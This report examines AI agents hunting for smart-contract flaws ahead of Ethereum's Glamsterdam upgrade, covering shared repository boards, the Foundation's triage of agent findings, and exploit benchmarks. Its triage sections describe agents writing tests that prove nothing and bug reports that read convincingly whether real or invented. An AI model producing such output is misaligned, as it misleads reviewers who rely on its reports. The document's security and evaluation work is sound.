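Neither researcher has published which language models the agents used, how many agents took part or what the search cost. These details would help others judge the result. A few agents searching over a weekend and hundreds searching for several weeks could both find "many potential problems", but a contract in which the larger search found none would be more likely to be safe. The cost would also show whether a small project could afford to run the same check on its own contracts.

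It is not publicly known who could read the board or post to it. GitHub repositories can be open to everyone or restricted to invited accounts. Outside researchers could check the candidates on an open board, but so could anyone hoping to exploit them after the fork. A restricted board is safer for the contracts' owners, but the public learns only what its members choose to report.

The most important missing information is the number of confirmed findings. Without it, nobody outside the project can tell whether "many" refers mostly to real flaws or false alarms. It is also unclear whether the agents found any of ChainSecurity's 13 examples, and what each researcher's agents had found before the two combined their efforts. Comparing the results from before and after would give the most direct evidence that the board itself helped.

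Keeping some of this private makes sense because a description of an unrepaired contract could help an attacker. That reason doesn't apply to the names of the models, the number of agents, the bill or the number of confirmed flaws.

### How a repository can serve as a message board

A repository is a folder of files with a record of every change to them. Programmers mostly use repositories for source code, but the files can contain any text, including notes from one agent to another. Each participant works on a copy. To share a change, the participant commits it, which records the new text with an author, a time and a short description, and then pushes the commit to the common copy on GitHub, from which the others fetch it.

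A shared repository suits AI agents because a language model doesn't keep its working notes between sessions unless somebody stores them. An agent starting a new session can read the repository to learn which contracts other agents have examined, what they suspected and which ideas they rejected. If a note turns out to be wrong, the repository's history shows which account added it and when.

The repository can also stop two agents from doing the same job. Suppose one agent wants to examine a lending contract. It fetches the latest files, sees that nobody has claimed the contract, adds a file named after the contract's address, and pushes it. A second agent, working from a copy made a minute earlier, tries to claim the same contract. GitHub rejects the second push because the shared copy has changed since then. The second agent has to fetch the changes before it can try again, so it finds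 the first agent's claim and moves on to another contract.

The method depends on the agents naming their claims consistently. If one names its file after the contract's address and the other after the project, the software will treat the files as unrelated and combine them automatically. Both agents will then examine the same contract unless one reads the other's claim and recognises it. If an agent stops halfway through a contract, its claim will also keep others away until somebody removes the file.

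Agents can start working this way without anybody designing it. *An Accidental Blackboard*, an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, describes two agents building separate parts of a planning program. One was writing the code that searched for plans, and the other was writing the code that evaluated them, which the search code needed. Each agent had a written work plan that the other could see. The developers noticed that when one agent marked a line as in progress, the other left that line alone. The work plans also recorded where the two parts had to connect, so each agent could tell what it was waiting for.

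### The Foundation's earlier practice

The Ethereum Foundation's Protocol Security team was already coordinating agents through repositories before October. Baxevanis (2026) described the team's method in July in *The triage is the product*. His account is the best public guide to how such a board can work, but the October board may have worked differently. The October board connected two organisations' agents, which were examining other people's contracts, whereas the earlier method served one team, whose agents all worked on one target at a time, mainly the software and cryptographic code on which the network depends. Baxevanis also warned that any particular set-up for this kind of work goes out of date within weeks.

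In the July method, many agents work in parallel and no central process hands out tasks. Each agent notes in the shared repository which task it is taking on, so that the others can avoid it, and adds its results there when it finishes. The team took the idea from an account by the AI company Anthropic of how a group of agents built a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. Baxevanis said the team does without a coordinator because that leaves one less piece of software to build and maintain, and less that can go wrong.

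The work divides into roles according to what the agents discover. Some agents do reconnaissance, turning general worries into testable claims. A useful hypothesis specifies the property that should hold, how it might fail, and what evidence would settle the question, whereas an instruction to audit a piece of code is too vague. Other agents each take one hypothesis, trace the relevant path through the code and try to make the failure happen. A third group reads what the team has accepted and rejected, writes the next batch of hypotheses and tracks which areas the agents have covered. The last role, validation, is to recheck each candidate independently and remove duplicates.

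For every candidate, the agent must fill in the same form, stating which component is at risk, how an attacker could reach it, which invariant should hold, how it might break, and what observable result would prove it. The agent also attaches a reproducer, a self-contained test that triggers the failure in the real code. The last entry is a key that identifies the suspected flaw, so that two agents don't pursue the same one under different descriptions.

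Choosing that key for deployed contracts would take some thought, because many contracts on Ethereum are copies of the same code at different addresses. If the key were the address, agents could report one flaw hundreds of times. Using the code instead would mean the board needed a separate list of every address at risk, because each copy may have a different owner and hold a different amount of money.

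The Foundation's agents also check candidates against a running list of issues that the team already knows about, has fixed or has rejected. Baxevanis found that without such a list, agents kept rediscovering and reporting the same closed issue. If two researchers ran separate searches, a candidate that one had ruled out would still look new to the other's agents.

### A second board, for Quick Slots

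The October effort also led to a second board, for a change that Ethereum might adopt after Glamsterdam. Ethereum divides time into 12-second slots, and in each slot one validator may add a block. In *EIP-8198*, Beekhuizen, Monnot and Busa (2026) propose cutting the slot to 10 seconds, a change they call Quick Slots. Monnot co-founded Ethlabs.

Shorter slots would make payments and deposits arrive sooner and reduce the losses of people who supply tokens to automated exchanges. Prices on these exchanges fall behind the wider market between blocks, and fast traders profit from the difference at the suppliers' expense. Beekhuizen and colleagues estimate that these losses grow with the square root of the time between blocks. Since √(10 ÷ 12) is about 0.91, shortening slots from 12 seconds to 10 would cut the losses by about 9 per cent. Allen, guayabyte and colleagues support the change for similar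 reasons and welcome its gradual approach in *A Take on Quick Slots*, published on the forum of the research company Flashbots.

The change is a danger to deployed contracts that measure time by counting blocks and assuming that each one takes 12 seconds. Any period they measure in blocks will be a sixth shorter, and any payments they make per block will go out a fifth faster. Contracts that read the time recorded in the current block will be unaffected. The table shows the effect on five cases, assuming that every slot contains a block. The first four use made-up figures, and the last is a contract that is part of Ethereum's own protocol.

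| What the contract counts in blocks | With 12-second slots | With 10-second slots |
|---|---:|---:|
| A timelock of 14,400 blocks | 48 hours | 40 hours |
| A token release spread over 2,628,000 blocks | 365 days | 304 days |
| Interest per block, set to give 5 per cent a year | 5 per cent | 6 per cent |
| An average price over 150 blocks | 30 minutes | 25 minutes |
| A store of the last 8,191 beacon roots | 27.3 hours | 22.8 hours |

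In the first case, users who object to a planned change would have eight hours less to withdraw their money. No transaction would fail, so a replay like the one the Foundation ran for Glamsterdam would be unlikely to reveal the problem. Someone has to read the contract and work out why its author chose that number of blocks. A search for code that reads the block number would produce a list of contracts to examine, but many would be harmless, because a contract can count blocks for reasons unrelated to time.

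The last row of the table involves a subtler problem. Beacon roots are short codes that summarise the state of Ethereum's consensus system, and contracts use them to verify facts about validators. The contract that stores them has 8,191 places and picks one by dividing the block's time, in seconds, by 8,191 and taking the remainder. As long as all slots are equally long, each new root overwrites the oldest one. But around the change, some blocks will be 12 seconds apart and others 10, so two blocks whose times differ by 2 × 8,191 = 16,382 seconds, about 4.6 hours, can be assigned the same place. Beekhuizen and colleagues calculate that about a third of the last 8,191 roots from before the upgrade will be overwritten early. A contract that looks up one of them will get an error rather than a wrong root, which limits the damage. Anyone who had considered only the periods before and after the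 change would have missed this problem.

Beekhuizen and colleagues list these effects in the proposal, along with the consequences for governance votes, bridges to other networks and software that predicts when a slot will occur. They do not credit the list to the agents, so it can't be counted as a result of the second board. Participants in *Discussion topic for EIP-8198* (2026), the proposal's public thread, didn't bring up any findings from that board either. They mostly debated how client software should store the length of a slot.

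### Checking before the design is final

The second board addresses Chiang's complaint because developers can still easily change or abandon Quick Slots. They are considering it for Hegotá but have not scheduled it. *EIP-8081* (Beiko, Stokes and colleagues, 2025) lists it among twenty proposals at that stage, and Hegotá has no activation date on any network. By contrast, the new gas rules were already running on Sepolia when ChainSecurity published its warning about EIP-8037.

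The proposal also lets developers fall back to longer slots, because it separates the software changes that would allow a different slot length from the choice of length. In *The Case for ⚡️🎰 Quick Slots in Hegota*, its supporters recommended first removing the 12-second assumption from all the clients, then measuring how fast the network could safely run, and only then choosing a length. If 10 seconds proves too short, developers can activate the new software with slots of up to 12 seconds, and at 12 seconds nothing would change for contracts. Beekhuizen and colleagues also allow slot lengths to change only at a hard fork, partly to give contract maintainers time to adapt.

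The Ethereum Foundation had asked for this kind of early check before the trouble with Hoodi. Its *EF Protocol* (2026), published on 7 September, graded 62 proposals for Hegotá on a scale from 0 to 4. Quick Slots averaged 2, which put it in the middle tier. Research teams gave it high marks, but the engineering teams that would have to deliver it gave it the lowest, because changing the slot length means readjusting so much else. The Foundation set four conditions for moving it up a tier: a specification that covers every expected change to the core protocol, a prototype of that specification, an in-depth assessment of the effects across the ecosystem, and confirmation that the proposal will not complicate a planned redesign of Ethereum's consensus system.

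A search of deployed contracts would help meet the third condition. The Foundation said it was strict because "discovering breakage late is how forks get delayed". Glamsterdam was delayed about six weeks later.

The drawback of checking early is that a proposal can change after somebody has analysed it. One example in the public thread used slots of 8 seconds, and the current figure of 10 may change again after testing. Some findings would still hold. A contract that treats 14,400 blocks as two days will be wrong at any slot length other than 12 seconds, though the size of the error will vary. A finding about the overwritten beacon roots depends on the exact lengths before and after the change, so somebody would have to redo it. Until the fork, developers will also keep deploying contracts that count blocks, and a search in 2026 can't include the ones deployed after it.

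## How real findings are separated from false ones

Baxevanis's July 2026 account of how the Ethereum Foundation's agents share work through a repository is mostly about checking what they find. The Foundation's Protocol Security team was surprised by how little of the work went into finding bugs and how much went into telling them apart from flaws that only looked real. No Ethereum team has published a fuller account of this checking. The two October researchers have not described how they checked their agents' candidate bugs, and there is no public evidence that the message board followed the Foundation's rules.

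Baxevanis compares an agent to a fuzzer, a program that feeds unusual inputs to software until something fails. A fuzzer reports a crash and the functions that were running when it happened. An agent also traces the path through the code, explains the harm an attacker could do, suggests a severity and often supplies a demonstration that runs. People find the agent's report easier to read and believe, but, as the cryptocurrency news site Unchained pointed out, it reads the same whether the bug is real or invented. Baxevanis therefore advises teams to count how many of an agent's candidate bugs turn out to be real and to ignore how many it produces.

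### From candidate to finding

The form for each candidate requires an observable result, such as a crash, a stall or an invalid input that the software accepts, so an agent can't get a candidate to the independent recheck just by writing that the code looks risky. The rule Baxevanis considers most important is that a candidate becomes a finding only when its reproducer works for someone who didn't write it. A test that works only for its author may depend on a setting or a leftover file on the author's machine. The team therefore uses one environment and one way of building and running the software. It also records what produced each reproducer, what information the agent had and which version of the code it tested, so anyone can repeat the test months later.

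The rule keeps persuasion out of the decision, because a test runs or fails to run regardless of how confident the write-up is. But it can also exclude real flaws. An agent may correctly suspect a flaw and write a bad test for it, so a failed reproducer doesn't prove that the code is safe. Baxevanis doesn't estimate how many real flaws his team misses this way.

### Tests that succeed for the wrong reason

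Some reproducers run perfectly and still prove nothing. Baxevanis lists three kinds of false positive that his team sees repeatedly.

One kind of false finding is a crash that happens only in a debug build. Programmers often compile software with extra checks during development, then leave some of those checks out of the version they release. If a number grows too large for the space reserved for it, the debug build may halt, while the released version wraps the number around to a different value and carries on. The crash therefore can't happen to anyone running the released software. The wrapped number might cause trouble later, but the agent would have to demonstrate that separately.

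Another kind of false finding depends on an input that cannot occur. Suppose a function divides a payment by the number of recipients, and it crashes when an agent calls it directly with zero recipients. If the program rejects every empty recipient list before it reaches that function, no attacker can cause the crash.

The remaining kind arises in formal verification, where people write a precise statement about a program and a computer checks a proof of it. The computer doesn't check whether the statement matches what its author meant. For example, an agent might prove that a contract rejects every withdrawal larger than the user's balance, but that would also be true of a broken contract that rejects all withdrawals. Such a proof gives false reassurance, which can be worse than a false alarm because nobody has a reason to look again.

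Programmers have always written some tests that check nothing, but Baxevanis says agents write them as quickly and confidently as good ones, so a team needs automatic checks to catch them. His team tells agents which properties matter and what counts as a finding, instead of giving them more detailed instructions. It avoids numbered procedures because agents keep following the steps after they stop making sense. He cites a study of the instruction files programmers leave for agents in repositories, in which extra requirements lowered the agents' success rate and raised costs by more than 20 per cent.

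### Reachability, cost and duplicates

If a candidate passes these checks, the team asks whether a real attacker could reach the flaw in a normal configuration, and how the cost to the attacker would compare with the damage to the network. Agents often mistake unreachable call chains for reachable ones. They also tend to rate a flaw's severity by how dramatic their own description sounds.

A report of a real crash can still be rejected because of the resources the attack requires. The Foundation runs a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. In the talk *Trust No Single Witness*, Shastry, another member of the Protocol Security team, described a report the team had confirmed, in which a single computer on the network could overload another. The team ruled the report out of scope because the attack used about as much of the attacker's resources as of the victim's, and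 nothing multiplied its effect.

Shastry summed up severity as amplification × propagation × asymmetry, meaning how much damage one action does, how far it spreads, and how few resources it takes from the attacker relative to the victim. This is a rule of thumb, since nobody has units for these quantities, but multiplying them means that a large value for one factor can't make a flaw severe if another is close to zero. For each report, the team compares the severity the reporter claimed, the rating from a group of agents, and an estimate based on how much of the network runs the affected client.

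Only one flaw found by the Foundation's agents was public when Baxevanis wrote. The flaw, listed as CVE-2026-34219 in the international catalogue of software vulnerabilities, was in the Rust version of gossipsub, which Ethereum's consensus clients use to exchange messages. An attacker could use it to crash a node remotely, which Unchained said could take a validator offline until its operator restarted it. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-34219* (2026), the developers fixed the flaw in version 0.49.4, and an official assessment of 31 March 2026 recorded no exploitation.

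Even for a confirmed flaw, the severity rating depends partly on the convention used. OSV's *GHSA-xqmp-fxgv-xvq5* (2026), the security advisory published on 30 March, gives the flaw two scores out of ten under successive versions of the same rating system, 5.9 (medium) under the older and 8.2 (high) under the newer. In both ratings, an attacker can stop the software from working but cannot read or alter its data. The scores differ because the two versions classify the difficulty of the attack differently.

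The same flaw shows why checking for duplicates requires care. The advisory text reproduced in vuln.today's *CVE-2026-34219* distinguishes it from CVE-2026-33040, a related flaw that the developers had already fixed. The newer flaw caused a crash at a different point in the code, which the earlier fix had not addressed. Anyone who compared only the component and the symptom could have dismissed the new report as a duplicate. Each entry on the team's list of known issues therefore has to identify the cause of a flaw precisely enough to distinguish it from similar ones.

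In the Foundation's method, agents can recommend an outcome, but a person decides which findings are real, which duplicate a known issue, and what the team will disclose and when.

### Flaws that take several steps

Baxevanis found that a single agent session reasons well about one event but is bad at finding flaws that depend on a sequence of events, where each step is valid and only the order is wrong.

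A simple case is a contract that lets people vote in proportion to the tokens they hold. Someone votes, moves the tokens to a second account and votes again from there. Each step is valid on its own, since the second account holds the tokens when it votes, but together the steps break the invariant that each token counts only once. An agent that examines each function separately may find nothing wrong.

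The number of possible sequences also grows quickly. A contract with 10 functions allows 10⁵ = 100,000 different sequences of five calls, before counting different callers and amounts. That is too many for a person to reason through one at a time, so programmers use a stateful test harness. It runs many sequences, keeps the contract's data from one call to the next, and checks after each call that the invariants still hold.

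Baxevanis uses agents to suggest which sequences the harness should run. He reports that this works well, but that agents used in place of the harness miss what he calls the most expensive bugs there are. Unchained linked the same pattern to several costly attacks in 2026 on decentralised finance, the lending, trading and other financial services that run on smart contracts. These services are among the contracts a search before Glamsterdam would most need to cover, so a search that relied on agents reading code could miss serious flaws in them.

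### How many candidates hold up

Most candidates are wrong, duplicates or out of scope. Baxevanis considers this normal, but he withheld his team's acceptance rates because he said they depend more on the code being examined than on the method. The rate is almost zero for mature code that people have already audited heavily. It is higher for less explored code. It is also higher for formally verified code, because the proof covers a model of the program, and people only assume that the deployed version matches it.

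His objection is reasonable for a single figure, but a range across several unnamed targets would have avoided it. Other teams could then have estimated how many candidates they would have to review for each real flaw, and so how many reviewers they would need.

For comparison, he cites a study by Anthropic in which an agent searched widely used Python software for bugs. The agent wrote property-based tests, which check whether a program's output obeys a given rule across many inputs, and produced about a thousand candidate reports. About 86 per cent of the top-ranked reports held up under expert review.

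That percentage covers only the top tier. If 50 of 1,000 reports were in the top tier, for example, 43 of them would be real, and the other 950 could include many more real flaws or hardly any. Applying the percentage to the October board's "many potential problems" therefore wouldn't give an estimate of endangered contracts. It does suggest that ranking can direct reviewers to a small group of reports that are mostly worth reading.

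Baxevanis also mentions that the internet company Cloudflare, which ran a similar search of its own systems, got better results from a narrow scope than from broad scanning. The agents searching before Glamsterdam had a narrow question, about gas, but they could ask it about a broad range of contracts written by many people, each with their own idea of what the code should do.

### Evidence that a deployed contract is in danger

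To show that Glamsterdam would endanger a contract, a reviewer needs to run the same actions twice from the same starting point, once under the current gas rules and once under the new ones. The upgrade is responsible only if the harm appears under the new rules alone. If the harm appears in both runs, the contract has an ordinary flaw, which is more urgent because someone could exploit it today. If it appears in neither, the suspected problem is unproven.

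Teams that test Ethereum's clients can instead compare the clients with each other. Shastry's team runs the same test on about 80 copies of the various clients and looks for any disagreement. In July 2025, this revealed a fault in one client about 12 hours after its programmers had introduced it, and they fixed it within two days. But the method can't find a contract that the upgrade endangers, because clients that follow Glamsterdam's rules correctly will all agree on the result, even when it costs a user money. Shastry acknowledges that the method also misses errors in the clients if every team misreads a specification in the same way.

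A reviewer also has to know what the contract is supposed to guarantee. Recording a failed payment as final may violate a guarantee to the recipient, or it may be what the contract's author intended.

Each of the three common false positives has a counterpart here. A test that uses the wrong rules is the equivalent of the debug build. EIP-8037 changed substantially during 2026, so a failure on an early test network may not occur under the final version. The agent also has to test the contract that people are using, with its current data. The source code on a project's website may be newer than the deployed code, and if the contract is behind a proxy, its logic may have changed since the agent last checked.

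Like an impossible input, a test that starts in the middle of a transaction with an amount of gas chosen by the tester may not reflect real use. In real use, that amount depends on the sender's limit, the cap on ordinary gas, what the outer contract has already used and the 63/64 rule. A convincing test has to begin with a complete transaction that an outsider could send. If only the project's own operator can send it, the problem may still cause an accident, but the agent has not demonstrated an attack.

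A test that checks only whether an inner call failed proves too little, because inner calls fail often and well-written contracts handle it. The test has to show lasting harm, such as money that its owner can no longer withdraw. In ChainSecurity's example of a lost claim, a reviewer would need to see what happens after the first transaction, including whether the contract refuses a second attempt with plenty of gas. If an administrator can reopen the claim, the loss may be temporary.

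The cost to the attacker is unlikely to rule out many of these findings. At the average base fee of early 2026, using all the ordinary gas that a transaction may have would cost

16,777,216 × 0.08 ≈ 1,342,000 gwei, or about 0.0013 ETH,

plus a tip and any charge for new state. If the attack destroyed a claim worth 10 ETH, the victim would lose more than 7,000 times as much as the attacker spent. If the claim was worth 0.001 ETH, the two would lose about the same, as in the report that Shastry's team rejected. A reviewer therefore has to look up how much money is at stake in each contract, and allow for the possibility that people will deposit more before the fork.

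The July rule is less suited to a search with a deadline. A candidate that nobody has reproduced by the day of the fork doesn't count as a finding, but the contract may still be vulnerable, and its owner will have lost the chance to repair it in time. It would make sense to rank these unresolved candidates by the money at risk and have people read the contracts at the top of the list. Baxevanis warns that a team that ignores the shortage of reviewers can wrongly declare code safe.

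### More reports and more reviewers

Reviewers on Ethereum already had too much to read before the October search. Shastry said in his talk that AI had "flooded" the Foundation's bounty programme, that report quality had become more uneven, and that triage had become the bottleneck. The client teams have the same problem. EconoTimes' *Consensys Plans Post-Quantum and AI Defense Push for Ethereum Clients* (2026) reports that Kanchan Kaur of the software company Consensys wrote that the team behind Teku, one of the clients, gets roughly 100 vulnerability reports in a typical year and that the number has climbed sharply. The same people also review code, run tests and release upgrades, and Consensys thinks this workload could cause mistakes.

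The increase extends well beyond cryptocurrency. *Needle problem?* (Ellis, 2026) estimated that real and worthless reports had both increased tenfold because AI had made it almost free to submit one. If a team once received 10 real reports and 90 false ones, it would now receive 100 real and 900 false. The proportion of real reports hasn't fallen, but there are 810 more false ones to reject and 90 more real flaws to repair. Ellis argued that the review queues were breaking because they were designed never to miss a real report.

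HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other organisations, has measured a smaller but still rapid increase. *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026) reports that the third quarter of 2026 was the company's busiest ever, with 130 per cent more reports than a year earlier and 22 per cent more than in the previous quarter. Programmes that cover open-source code had even higher submission rates, partly because several researchers were running AI tools on the same repositories and reporting the same flaws. Most smart contracts that hold a lot of money also have public code, so their owners can expect similar duplication.

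HackerOne now uses agents to close clear cases of spam, duplicates and reports that don't apply. The agents process close to half of all reports, and Lee says they match or beat the company's human analysts on these simpler decisions. If a researcher comments on a report an agent has closed, the report goes back to a person. Report volume is 2.3 times what it was a year earlier, so the remaining half is still about 1.15 times the previous year's total, and it contains the harder cases.

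Ethereum projects can use a similar tool called *HackenProof Triage Skill*, a set of reusable instructions for handling reports to the bounty platform HackenProof. ethereum.org lists it among its tools for agents. An agent using it checks whether a report concerns the right version of the code and falls within the programme's scope, looks for duplicates, and proposes a severity. At the software company Elastic, an automated system tries to reproduce a report when an initial analysis recommends it, and people then review the results.

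Running a stranger's reproducer can be dangerous because the test may contain an attack. Shastry's team therefore runs each one inside an isolated machine with no network connection. The team's agents check whether the test works and whether the result matches the reporter's claim, and they have to answer "unsure" when the evidence is unclear. The agents still accept some false findings and reject some real ones, so a person settles the disagreements.

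The Foundation also moved to double its Protocol Security team in November 2026. The team had about ten people in 2025, according to a Foundation page from that year. The Foundation had cut 20 per cent of its workforce shortly before Baxevanis published his notes, according to The Block's *Ethereum Foundation says AI agents find real bugs* (2026). On 23 November, Kev Wedderburn wrote on the Foundation's blog that models were already finding bugs in production software faster than people could review them, including thousands in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

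More reviewers will help, but Ellis says hiring alone can't fix triage, because the work is varied and easy to get wrong. Knowledge of the code is also scarce. Shastry described his team as generalists who know enough about each client to pass on the serious reports, while the client teams have the detailed knowledge and make the repairs. For a deployed contract, the specialist is whoever wrote it, and for some older contracts that person may no longer be available.

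## How well agents find flaws, alone and together

Ethereum's reviewers don't have time to spare for checking the possible flaws an agent reports, so a search is only worth running if it finds enough real ones. The two October researchers were counting on agents to find flaws in smart contracts, and on a shared board to help them find more. Several teams have tested agents on contracts since late 2025, but the best evidence on whether sharing helps comes from ordinary software and programming exercises.

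### The first contract benchmarks

In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues published SCONE-bench, a collection of 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. The work was a project of Anthropic's fellowship programme and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. For each contract, an agent receives the source code and a private copy of the blockchain as it stood at a past block, and has an hour to find and exploit a flaw. It succeeds if it finishes with at least 0.1 ether more than it started with, or 0.1 of the equivalent currency on another blockchain. With eight attempts at each contract, ten models together solved 207 of the 405, or 51 per cent.

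The models' training data may have included accounts of many of these attacks, so Xiao and colleagues also looked separately at attacks that happened after the data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model, solved 13 of 20.

They then tried 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws, which is closer to the situation before Glamsterdam. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 both found two new flaws. The GPT-5 search cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. The cost per flaw was much higher, at $1,738, because nearly all the money went on contracts where the agent found nothing. Xiao and colleagues couldn't find a way to contact the developer of one of the two flawed contracts, and a real attacker exploited the flaw four days after the agent found it.

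OpenAI and the cryptocurrency investment firm Paradigm followed in February 2026 with EVMbench, which tests finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes 117 serious flaws from 40 audits, most of them public contests in which auditors compete to find problems. In the first task, the agent reads a project's code and reports the flaws it finds. In the second, it repairs the code without breaking anything else. In the third, it attacks a contract on a private test chain and tries to take all the money.

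According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*, the best agents at launch exploited 72 per cent of the flaws but detected only 45.6 per cent. OpenAI observed that agents did best when they had an explicit goal and could keep trying until the money was gone. When they had to find every flaw in a project, they sometimes stopped after the first.

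The answer key also has errors. The auditing firm OpenZeppelin (2026) found that at least four flaws marked in the key as high severity could not be exploited in practice. An agent that correctly ignored them would have lost marks.

### Later scores

Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, repeated the detection task in March with 26 combinations of model, settings and supporting software. The best score was almost unchanged, at 47.5 per cent. They then tested agents on 22 real attacks that happened after every model in the study had been released. The best agent detected 65 per cent of the flaws, but no agent turned one into a profitable attack.

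*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) reports results from running SCONE-bench on 12 attacks reported since the start of that year. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that Peng and colleagues had not tested, succeeded on all 12. The model was stronger, but the task was also easier in some ways. SCONE-bench gives the agent information about balances and exchanges and allows it eight attempts, whereas Peng and colleagues made agents fetch the blockchain data and prepare the necessary tokens themselves.

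*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used 541 past attacks and gave each agent a deployed contract's address to start from. About a fifth of the contracts had no published source code, so for those the agent had to work from a partial reconstruction. The table gives the best scores from each test, except in the last row, where all three scores are from GPT-5.5.

| Test | Source | Detected | Exploited | Repaired |
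|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SCONE-bench, 20 recent attacks | Xiao and colleagues | – | 65% | – |
| EVMbench at launch | The Decoder | 45.6% | 72% | 41.5% |
| 22 recent attacks | Peng and colleagues | 65% | 0% | – |
| SCONE-bench, 12 newer attacks | Cheng and colleagues | – | 100% | – |
| CyberChainBench | Huang and colleagues | 37.5% | 43.7% | 23.4% |

The scores vary too much for any one of them to predict what share of flaws an agent will find elsewhere. The repair score is also limited, because Huang and colleagues could test repairs on only 94 of their 541 contracts. The others had no proxy or lacked the source code or transaction records that the test required.

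An agent's setup can matter as much as its model. In *Shuttle* (2026), a November study of auditing workflows, a better workflow raised the share of flaws found in 13 unfamiliar projects from 28.6 per cent to 70.3 per cent with the same model. One run on one project cost $4.92. Nethermind's *AuditAgent on EVMBench* reports a 67 per cent detection rate for the company's own auditing tool, compared with 47 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

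Models have also improved since the spring. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests attacks on the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Its predecessor scored 78.5 per cent. The test doesn't involve smart contracts, but the improvement suggests that the scores in the table underestimate what agents could do by late 2026.

### False alarms

The detection scores measure recall, the share of known flaws that an agent finds, but not precision, the share of its reports that are correct. An agent could get perfect recall by reporting every line of code as a flaw. OpenAI acknowledges that EVMbench has no reliable way to check whether a flaw is real when an agent reports it but the human auditors did not.

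*When LLM Architectures Meet Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (2026) reports that the small open model Gemma-3 12B had a recall of 96 per cent and a precision of 18 per cent across nine kinds of contract flaw. The model raised more than four false alarms for each real flaw it found.

Stronger models can do much better. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to search 281 open-source projects, and outside security firms reviewed 1,900 of the 23,019 candidate flaws it found. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that 90.8 per cent of the reviewed candidates were real. But these projects were ordinary software, and the rate may differ for the 21,119 candidates that nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed.

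Precision also depends on how rare the flaws are. Suppose a search covers 10,000 contracts, of which Glamsterdam would endanger 20. An agent that found 70 per cent of the endangered contracts and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others would report 14 real cases and about 100 false ones. The search might be cheap. One pass over all 10,000 contracts would cost about $13,000 at $1.30 each, which is what GPT-5.5 cost per contract in CyberChainBench's detection task. Most of the effort would go into sorting the real cases from the false ones among the 114 reports.

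### Searching for a future danger

The contracts in these benchmarks already contain a flaw under the current rules. Before Glamsterdam, agents have to work out whether a sound contract would become unsafe under rules that mainnet has never used, and none of the benchmarks tests that.

Knowledge of past attacks helps less with that question. Peng and colleagues found that agents reliably caught well-known kinds of flaw, and that all or nearly all of the agents detected 6 of the 22 recent flaws. No one has yet attacked a mainnet contract through the new gas rules, so a model can't have learned from examples of such attacks. Its training data also probably contains the old gas prices far more often than the new ones, so it may use the old prices unless its instructions include the current specification.

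SCONE-bench measures success by the attacker's profit, so some relevant attacks would score zero, such as a griefing attack that destroyed a stranger's claim and gained the attacker nothing.

In another respect, the October agents had an easier task, because they had a specific danger to look for. Peng and colleagues cite an EVMbench experiment in which context provided by people raised an agent's exploit score from 65.2 per cent to 95.7 per cent. From 13 October, anyone could give an agent ChainSecurity's explanation of how returning gas after a failure might cause harm. This explanation would probably help less than a hint about a particular contract, but it is much more specific than asking the agent to find anything wrong.

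Running the same agent again is one way to catch what it missed, though the benefit is limited. In *Shuttle*, three runs together found 78.9 per cent of the flaws. If each run had missed flaws at random, the three would have found about

1 − (1 − 0.703)³ ≈ 97 per cent.

The runs must often have missed the same flaws. PentesterLab (2026) describes a test in which repetition helped more. The security company Aikido ran ten models three times each on 32 recently disclosed vulnerabilities, and combining the three runs substantially improved coverage for most models.

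### Forty-five agents and a shared forum

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports the closest available test of a message board. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instructions, their own computers and a shared forum, and asked them to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided which findings were both valid and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran agents that worked independently, each on an assigned part of the code.

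With Mythos Preview, the agents on the forum found 266 vulnerabilities and the independent agents found 21. But the forum group also did much more work. AI companies measure a model's work in tokens, which are fragments of text and have nothing to do with the tokens that contracts hold. The forum group used 27 million and the independent agents 6.5 million, so the rates were

forum: 266 ÷ 27 ≈ 9.9 vulnerabilities per million tokens

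independent: 21 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 3.2 vulnerabilities per million tokens.

Even this threefold difference is misleading, because the independent agents had to stay in each project's core directories, while the forum group could search anywhere and made about half its finds elsewhere. Within the core directories, Anthropic considered the two methods comparable in tokens per vulnerability. Much of the forum group's advantage may therefore have come from its freedom to choose where to look. An experiment that gave independent agents the same freedom would show how much of the advantage came from sharing.

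The forum group found vulnerabilities at a roughly constant rate throughout the run. If a search for endangered contracts went the same way, the number it had listed by the day of the fork would depend largely on the budget, and many could still be missing.

The forum group found only 12 of the 21 vulnerabilities that the independent agents found, although it used about four times as many tokens. Random variation between runs may explain some of this, since the Aikido test suggests that two independent searches might also have had little in common.

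The overlap also gives a rough idea of how many vulnerabilities the forum group missed. The group found 12 of the independent agents' 21, so if those 21 were typical of the core directories, it had found about 57 per cent of all the vulnerabilities there. The true share is probably lower, because both methods tend to find the easy ones. The two Ethereum researchers could have made a similar estimate by comparing their lists before combining their searches. The comparison no longer works once agents read one another's notes and avoid repeating work.

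Checking contracts is a reasonable match for the task in this experiment. An agent can usually examine one contract without waiting for another agent to finish, and Anthropic found that groups worked well on problems that divide in this way. Groups did poorly when Anthropic asked them to build a computer game together, which made them depend on one another's code. Agents on the forum built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of vulnerability. An agent on the Ethereum board might similarly learn to recognise one risky use of gas and look for it in many projects.

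A board can save agents duplicate work even if it doesn't help them find more flaws. Anthropic tracks the flaws its models have found in open-source software, and its *About this dashboard* records that the company lowered three of its totals in November 2026 after discovering that many of the findings it had reported were duplicates.

The quality of the findings is less certain. An agent made the final decision on each of the 266, and Anthropic does not report how many a person confirmed. The number of findings also depended heavily on the model, as a forum group running Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41.

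### What shared notes can spread

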